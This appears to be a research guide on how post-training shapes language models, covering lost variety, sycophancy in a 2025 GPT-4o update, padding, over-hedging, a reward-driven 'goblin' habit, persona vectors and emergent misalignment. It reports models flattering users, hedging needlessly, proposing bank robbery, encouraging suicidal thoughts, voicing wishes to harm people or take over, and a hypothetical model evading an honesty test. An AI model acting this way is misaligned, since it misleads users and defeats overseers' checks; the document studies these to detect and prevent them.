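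To summarise such counts, Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp( −Σ p_i · log p_i )

where p_i is the share of idea i. Four equally common ideas give 4, and the number falls towards 1 as one idea takes over. It was 6.2 for all their responses but only 1.9 for the 617 that committed to a single metaphor. Most of the rarer comparisons came from responses that offered the user a menu of several, a habit of five of the 15 models.

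The criticism therefore undermines the claim of two clusters more than the claim of sameness. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how alike the models' answers usually are. Because *Artificial Hivemind* compares finished models with each other, it can't show which stage of training made them similar. West and Potts's design is better for that question because it compares each post-trained model with its own base model.

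### Why a taste for the familiar reduces variety

In the example about the blue sky, the reweighting formula kept a clear explanation a hundred times as common as one in verse, because both earned the same reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't like them equally, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under the reference model:

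r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reward the response deserves, and α is the strength of the bias. The full version has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r_true(y)/β ) · exp( (α/β) · log π_ref(y) )

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

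If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10,000 to 1. The explanation in verse is as good as before, but users will almost never see it.

The bias also matters when the answers start out closer together. Suppose the reference model tells four equally funny jokes about coffee (the shares are invented), and α is 0.5:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Effective number |
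|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.9 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 2.4 |

Because of the bias, weakening the KL penalty makes the most typical joke more common, even though nobody thinks it is the funniest. All three rows would be the same without the bias.

To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The response that a base model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful, with an α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

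The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Neither value can be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 per token is only about 0.003 on the formula's scale. The paired responses were also matched only for correctness. A clearer or better organised response may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of the measured bias is good judgement.

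A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. They asked successive versions of Tulu's 70-billion-parameter model to continue poems, and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity of the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8% and the version after DPO 10.8%. More than two thirds of the loss therefore happened before the model had trained on any preferences. Supervised fine-tuning may reduce variety because its examples share a consistent style, which developers usually want. Some of the base model's variety may also have come from text that continued the poem badly, and losing that does no harm.

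### Getting the variety back

Much of the lost variety is still in the model, and a prompt can bring it out. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee. A trained model asked for one joke gives its most likely one. When the request is for a distribution, they argue, the most likely reply is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

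On the poem task, the DPO version of Tulu scored about 30% for variety with this prompt, compared with 10.8% for ordinary requests. The higher score is two thirds of the base model's, and reaching it didn't require changing any parameters. Across poems, stories and jokes, the prompt multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

It is less certain that the probabilities are what helps. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

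| Task | One response per request | List of responses | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain for jokes, but it made almost no difference for stories until the prompt also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers and found it no better than asking for all the answers. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 90% of the valid ones with a plain request and 84% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues' original wording, which puts the instructions in the system prompt, did worse, at 69% for GPT-4o and 79% for Llama. Someone who wants variety should therefore try a plain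 list first.

A list uses more tokens than a single response, and someone has to choose from it. Its items can also be worse. Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once, especially in smaller models. In larger models, they avoided the loss by having the model reason before listing or by asking for further lists in later turns. Users can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%, and a lower threshold gives more unusual results.

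Variety also matters to developers who use a model to write training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned three small models on each set. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3%, and questions from repeated lists with probabilities raised it to 37.5%.

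A common sign of lost variety is that repeated requests produce the same opening, plot or comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, three stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman called Elara who had left her side of the bed cold. To test for lost variety, a developer can draw about 50 responses per prompt before and after each stage of training, label the main idea of each, and compare the effective number of ideas. Human answers to the same prompts would provide the baseline that the Hivemind studies lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring training by tracking the entropy of the responses, the share of word sequences that are unique, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the policy is probably collapsing onto a few responses.

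### When less variety is better

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 70% of samples and Sydney in 30%, the variation is just error. Sharpening helps in such cases, as it did in Karan and Du's mathematics experiments. A company that answers customers' questions about refunds also wants the same answer every time, even though many wordings would be acceptable.

Post-training changes the same parameters for every kind of request, so a developer who rewards consistent answers in mathematics may also make the model's jokes more alike. A single score for variety can't separate the benefit from the harm, so the test needs one group of prompts with a single right answer and another with many. Answers should converge in the first group and stay varied in the second. Prompting for several answers is a good remedy because users can do it only when they want variety. On Zhang and colleagues'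 open-ended factual questions, it produced more of the valid answers, and nearly every answer was still correct.

West and Potts add that unpredictability isn't always safe. An agent that bargains for a user needs to hide its next move, but the same skill is useful for deception, so losing some of it may be a benefit.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, for instance by praising weak work or giving up a correct answer when they object. Preference training can encourage it because people often like being agreed with and can't always tell when the agreement is wrong.

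The best-documented case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

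The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user feedback probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model is equally likely to give an honest reply or a flattering one (all numbers are invented). The main reward is 2 for honesty and 1 for flattery. The reward from users' feedback is 0 for honesty and 3 for flattery. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula gives:

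| Weight on users' feedback | Total for honest reply | Total for flattering reply | Share of honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 12% |

The default changes abruptly between weights of 0.2 and 0.4 because the difference between the totals changes sign, and the formula responds exponentially to that difference. A developer who tried 0.2 would see almost no harm and might expect little more at 0.4.

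OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial was a weak check for sycophancy. It partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a training reward, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well in it.

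A more independent test changes only what the user seems to want. The tester submits the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compares the assessments. In another version, the tester asks a factual question and, if the model answers correctly, replies "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason. The share of correct answers that the model then abandons directly measures sycophancy. This version needs a control in which the first answer is wrong and the user's objection is right, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

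The simplest remedy is to give users' approval less weight and add comparisons in which an honest reply beats a flattering one. This loses some useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Pushing too hard could also make the model cold or needlessly argumentative. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, acknowledges that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI also planned to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. That policy delays some updates, including a few that testers were wrong to distrust.

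### Length

Kirk and colleagues mention that RLHF models tend to write longer responses. Some of the extra length may be useful, because fuller answers are often better. The fault arises when raters or the reward model reward length itself. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 points for every 100 words, whatever the words contain, and β is 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If two equally good answers start out equally likely and one is 300 words longer, the longer one becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other.

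Typicality bias doesn't predict raters' preference for long answers. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a preference for probable responses would favour short ones if it applied to the whole text. Long answers must appeal to raters for some other reason, perhaps that they look thorough and checking every sentence takes time.

A developer should suspect padding if the average answer gets longer from one checkpoint to the next while accuracy stays level, or if answers often end by repeating themselves. The later answers may be longer because they contain more. To tell the difference, the developer can take a few hundred good answers, add a paragraph to each that restates what it has already said, and have the reward model score both versions. If the padded versions score higher on average, the reward model is giving higher scores for words that add nothing. Having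 people judge the same pairs would show whether the reward model learned this bias from them.

One remedy for padding is to subtract a small amount of reward for each word. This takes little work, but it also penalises answers that need the space, such as a proof or a set of legal conditions, and the policy may save words by dropping steps or caveats. Training the reward model on the edited pairs, with the unpadded version labelled as better, targets padding more directly. It takes more work, and if the pairs cover only one kind of padding, the policy may learn another. Users also don't always want short replies. For example, many readers rely on the summary at the end of a long report, even though it repeats earlier material.

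Differences in length can also distort tests of variety. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in their instruction-following models, but they think their measures suit short texts, and most such measures depend partly on length. Testers should therefore compare two models' variety on responses of similar length.

### Hedging

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. A comparison records which response a labeller chose but not the reason. If labellers often choose the cautious response when a question is uncertain, the reward model may learn to score phrases like "it depends" and "there is no way to know" highly whatever the question. Reinforcement learning would then train the language model to use them even on questions it could answer plainly.

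Detecting this requires comparing hedging with accuracy, because some questions warrant caution and a count of cautious phrases can't separate them from the rest. A developer can ask each factual question 20 times, group the questions by how often the model is right, and measure how often it hedges in each group. If it hedges in 60% of answers both to questions it nearly always gets right and to questions it usually gets wrong, its hedging doesn't help the reader judge which answers are reliable. Rates of something like 5% and 80% would be useful.

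Simply penalising cautious phrases would lower both numbers and leave the model stating its mistakes with confidence. It is better to give labellers the correct answer or the model's measured accuracy, and ask them to reward caution only where the model is often wrong. That makes each comparison slower and more expensive, and it works only for questions with known answers. Nobody can measure accuracy this way for advice about a career or a relationship, so labellers still have to judge how much caution is reasonable.

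### A favourite word

Models also overuse particular words, and the cause can be very specific. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't very concerned until the habit became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

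Its investigators then found that the word appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the difference.

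To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with creatures, which nobody had intended. Mentioning creatures was presumably an easy way to sound playful, and the reward couldn't distinguish it from playfulness in general.

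Training applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion. The reweighting formula would not predict that, but a network that shares its parameters across prompts could easily behave this way. The habit could also spread through data, because OpenAI reused its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

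This is OpenAI's own account, and the comparison of rewards is a correlation, since responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the creature in each response with an ordinary comparison and scoring the response again would test whether the word itself raised the reward. Use of the word fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that also removed the prompt that encouraged it, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread beyond the prompt, because it never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

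The case also differs from the loss of variety that typicality bias would cause. Goblins are rare in ordinary explanations, so a preference for familiar text would have made them rarer. Instead, a reward made an unusual choice common. A rater may reasonably enjoy one such metaphor, and it became tiresome only through repetition. Raters and reward models score responses one at a time or in small groups, so they cannot penalise a phrase for appearing in thousands of other conversations.

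Detecting the fault therefore requires counting words across many responses. A developer can run the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, compare how often each word appears per million words, and read examples of the words that have increased most, since some increases are legitimate. When OpenAI examined its list of suspect animal words, it found that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

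OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. An instruction is quick to add and easy to reverse, but it takes up space in every prompt and leaves the tendency in the model, so the habit returns as soon as someone deletes the line. Filtering changes the training data, but a crude filter discards good examples about actual frogs and pigeons. If the reward still favours playful metaphors in general, the model may start overusing a different creature.

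## Checking which character the model answers as

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A developer who could predict which behaviours spread together would know where else to test. According to one theory, the persona selection model, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voice of many different characters, and post-training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. If so, training on one behaviour should also change other behaviours that the same sort of character would show.

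### One character among many

To continue a novel or a forum thread, a base model has to predict what a particular speaker would say next. Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 by treating a chatbot's replies as role play. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the early version of this view held that the model is a simulator and the assistant is one fleeting role among many. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat the assistant as more important than the other roles. They argue that post-training refines the model's picture of this character, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

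To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Training should make the assistant more like that character. As a formula, this is Bayes' rule again:

P(character | prompt, response) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

Suppose a model could answer a programmer as one of three characters, who put a security flaw into code that nobody asked to be insecure with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 80%. If the user requests insecure code, say for a lesson, all three are equally likely to write it. The numbers are invented:

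| Character | Before training | After one unrequested flaw | After two unrequested flaws | After requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 29% | 1% | 94% |
| Careless | 5% | 46% | 41% | 5% |
| Malicious | 1% | 25% | 58% | 1% |

Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the base model on new evidence in this way. But the example shows how the theory differs from the view that fine-tuning trains separate habits. If writing insecure code were just a habit, training on it should make the model write more insecure code without changing its advice about money or marriage. Whether the user had asked for the flaw also shouldn't matter much, since the response is the same either way.

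Other results fit the theory. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. They also cite a model trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

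*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the assistant's traits, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. The rule doesn't obviously predict this. The assistant seems to pick up traits from characters it resembles, perhaps because the model represents the assistant and those characters in overlapping ways.

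### Directions for single traits

At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, found directions in this space for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Lambert notes that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A program turns the description into prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it, a judge model discards responses that fail to do so, and the program subtracts the average activations:

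persona vector = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Venhoff and colleagues used a similar method to steer base models towards reasoning operations.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four such vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the final post-trained model. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

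Post-training changed how strongly each vector could steer the model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect only for impoliteness, DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR changed little further. These figures measure the model's response to steering, so they don't show how often it is rude or malicious by default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", but the experiment can't establish that much, because it shows only that pretraining supplies directions for some traits, and a character is a stable combination of many.

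### Where the assistant sits

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In every model, the roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The activations for the model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions.

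The assistant axis is the average activation during ordinary answers minus the average across the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

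Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona produced harmful responses in 65–89% of cases, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the same questions came without the persona. Steering the models towards the assistant substantially lowered the rate of harmful responses to the persona prompts, often because the model redirected the answer to something harmless instead of refusing.

To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The steered models completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants more often, and mentioned a religious purpose less often. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model could already write, and to acquire other traits, such as being an AI, later.

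### Drift in long conversations

The post-trained models didn't always stay near the assistant end. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI systems are self-aware.

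The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, explaining 53–77% of the variation, but it poorly predicted how far the position had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it. This suggests that long conversations cause drift mainly by leading users to send messages of the second kind, and that a practical question might bring the model back toward the assistant end.

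Some movement is harmless, since a model should sound different when it comforts someone than when it fixes code. To test whether position is related to harm, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models various roles in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

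Lu and colleagues also tried to limit drift by capping activations:

h ← h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If h·v is at or above τ, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula moves the activation along v until h·v equals τ, without changing it in any other direction. With the cap on several layers, harmful responses to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. In one conversation, uncapped Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and the cap prevented this. However, a cap could make a model worse at fiction or role play that the user wants.

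### Narrow training, broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known test of whether training on one behaviour changes the whole character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws, and then asked the models questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the reported rates of misaligned answers as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen coding model. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

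Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't change in this way, so training on code isn't enough to cause the change. The more revealing control changes the apparent intent. Marks and colleagues report that the same kind of response no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt used this method, called inoculation prompting, the rate in a Qwen model fell from 4.75% to zero. The invented table predicts this result, which is hard to explain with a theory of separate habits.

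Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, perhaps because absurd answers look like jokes.

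Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. They think the training drew on something already in the model, because a reward carries much less information than a written answer. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from its pretraining text. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining-style documents. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models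 less misaligned. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm, so the models may have drawn on more than one kind of character.

Drake and Eberstadt found further causal evidence in open models. They took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, which suggests that the direction accounts for only part of the effect.

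### How robust the effect is

Rates vary enormously with the model, the data and the method of training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports one of the largest effects, from training Llama on risky financial advice. Among the smallest is a result from Drake and Eberstadt, who compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, the light form that trains only small additions to the weights. At the other end of the argument, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and still found some misaligned answers:

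| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA | Insecure code | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, full fine-tuning | Insecure code | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scatological themes | 4.5% |

These studies used different questions and scoring, so we can't use the table to rank the datasets. It does show that a rate of about 5% isn't good evidence of a malicious persona unless a matched control scores much lower, because unusual data may simply weaken a model's earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt had such a control, since secure code produced almost no misaligned answers in the same tests. The rates of 20% and above are also much harder to explain by weakened safety training.

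Full fine-tuning of Qwen on openly harmful medical advice did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of over 20%. Drake and Eberstadt think that adopting a bad character is an easy way for a model to lower its loss. In their view, a model adopts the character when training can change only a few directions in the weights, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to teach it insecure code as a narrow skill. If they are right, a safe result with one training method is weak evidence that another will be safe.

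The measured misalignment rate also depends on how responses are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same responses with different judge models and thresholds, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

The damage may also be harder to undo than some results suggest. Wang and colleagues brought GPT-4o's misalignment down to 0.1% with 35 short training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery when they trained a misaligned Qwen model on safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but the change in behaviour didn't consistently coincide with the abrupt change in the weights that earlier work had linked to misalignment.

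### Whether the character is a cause or a summary

Saying that a model answers as a malicious character may describe its answers without explaining what causes them. Gupta and colleagues warn that researchers often treat a correlation between activations and a human-like trait as causal, when both may come from wording, role play or a loss of general ability. *Where is the Mind?* adds that models often behave too inconsistently to be explained by one coherent set of beliefs and goals.

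The steering experiments partly address this objection, because adding or removing a direction changes the model's behaviour. The direction is therefore more than a label researchers attached afterwards. But the experiments don't show that it represents a character. It might represent a hostile tone that makes harmful content more likely, and the ten features Wang and colleagues found produced different mixtures of bad behaviour.

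Marks and colleagues reply that inconsistent behaviour can arise when a model imitates a character badly, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. Their example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, said this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any odd behaviour could count as bad imitation. The theory gains more support from predicting a result, such as the effect of requesting insecure code, than from explaining one afterwards.

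### Whether training can build something new

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to imitate, as in networks that learned chess and Go from random starting weights. A language model trained heavily enough on rewards might likewise develop dispositions that no character in the pretraining text had. The forum post *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* makes a related objection, arguing that people can form an identity by reflecting on their own past behaviour, and that this is more than choosing from a fixed set of personalities.

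A system could deceive users even if none of its characters is deceptive. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, Bob's denial is honest, and both characters would pass an honesty test.

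They reply mainly that reusing a character is simpler than building new goals. Post-training consists mostly of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written the assistant's part, so a network that can already imitate such people needs only small changes. They cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. They also say the theory didn't seem to become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they didn't measure this. They expect the argument from small changes to weaken as post-training grows.

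One of their own experiments shows that post-training also affects text outside the assistant's turns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote that the coin had come up for the dice problem 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. Across variants of this test, its base model was close to even. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's text. The experiment can't show whether a character's traits carried over into other text or the network as a whole has the preference.

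### What to measure before release

A developer can start by screening the training data. *Persona Vectors* describes a way to do this by measuring how far each response lies along the vector for an unwanted trait. Some prompts raise the score whatever the answer, so the developer compares each score with that of the model's own response to the same prompt, then reads the examples with the largest increases. Wang and colleagues found that internal checks can also give early warning. Their toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

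A high score justifies investigating the direction but not automatically suppressing it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the misaligned share rose from about 24% to about 50%. Failing to find a vector also doesn't prove that a model is safe. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a related fine-tuned model to recover a direction that the usual method couldn't extract.

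Drift tests need conversations of 10 or 15 turns about emotional problems and the model's nature, with coding conversations for comparison. The developer should record the model's position on the assistant axis at each turn and insert a few requests that the assistant should decline. If the position moves but the answers stay sound, the model has probably only changed its tone.

The most direct test of emergent misalignment is to ask the model questions far from the subject it was trained on. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a set that included 24 open-ended questions (some in altered formats), 48 questions on matters such as vulnerable users and medical advice, and 8 about the model's identity. It collected 100 responses to most of them, and small samples can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Results should also be broken down by behaviour, because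 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

The developer should put the same questions to the model before training and to a copy trained on harmless data of similar length and style. They should use more than one judge and read a sample of the answers. Some prompts should resemble the training data, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. For a model trained on insecure code, the developer could ask the unrelated questions inside a coding template.

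## Checking what a round of training changed

A developer can measure how a round of training changed a model's scores by asking it the same questions before and after. A lower score may mean that the model has lost an ability, has stopped using it by default, or now writes its answers in a form that the scorer rejects. To find out which, the developer can compare scores at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), look at what changed inside the network, and then try to restore whatever seems to be missing.

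### Scores after each stage

Comparing a model before and after a round of training is fair only if the questions, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and limit on response length all stay the same. For example, training a model to reason at greater length can look harmful if the limit is low and helpful if it is high.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores after each stage of post-training, all with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model went through SFT, then DPO, then 750 steps of RLVR, which the developers later extended to 2,300 steps:

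| Test | Score after SFT | Change from DPO | Change from RLVR | Change from longer RLVR | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +3.8 | 1.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | −3.3 | +8.4 | +4.8 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar exact instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | −2.6 | +13.2 | +20.5 | not given |
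| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | +3.9 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 55.7 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −1.4 | 4.2 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | +9.5 | −4.4 | −5.1 | 3.5 |

The developers measured the noise by running their tests three times on 14 models and averaging the standard deviations. The last column is 2√2, or about 2.8, times that average. If each score came from a single run, chance alone would produce a larger difference about 5% of the time.

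DPO improved mathematics, programming and chat but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. RLVR more than reversed that decline, but the chat score fell back to where it had been after SFT. The changes on GPQA and the gain in mathematics from the first 750 steps of RLVR are all within the noise. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, DPO also lowered both instruction scores and RLVR raised them well above their starting point, so that pattern is probably real. But the smaller model's chat score rose slightly after RLVR, so RLVR may not lower chat scores in general.

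The noise column covers only the random variation from sampling answers. Repeating a whole stage with the training examples in a different order could also change the scores, but few developers can afford to run a stage twice to measure that effect.

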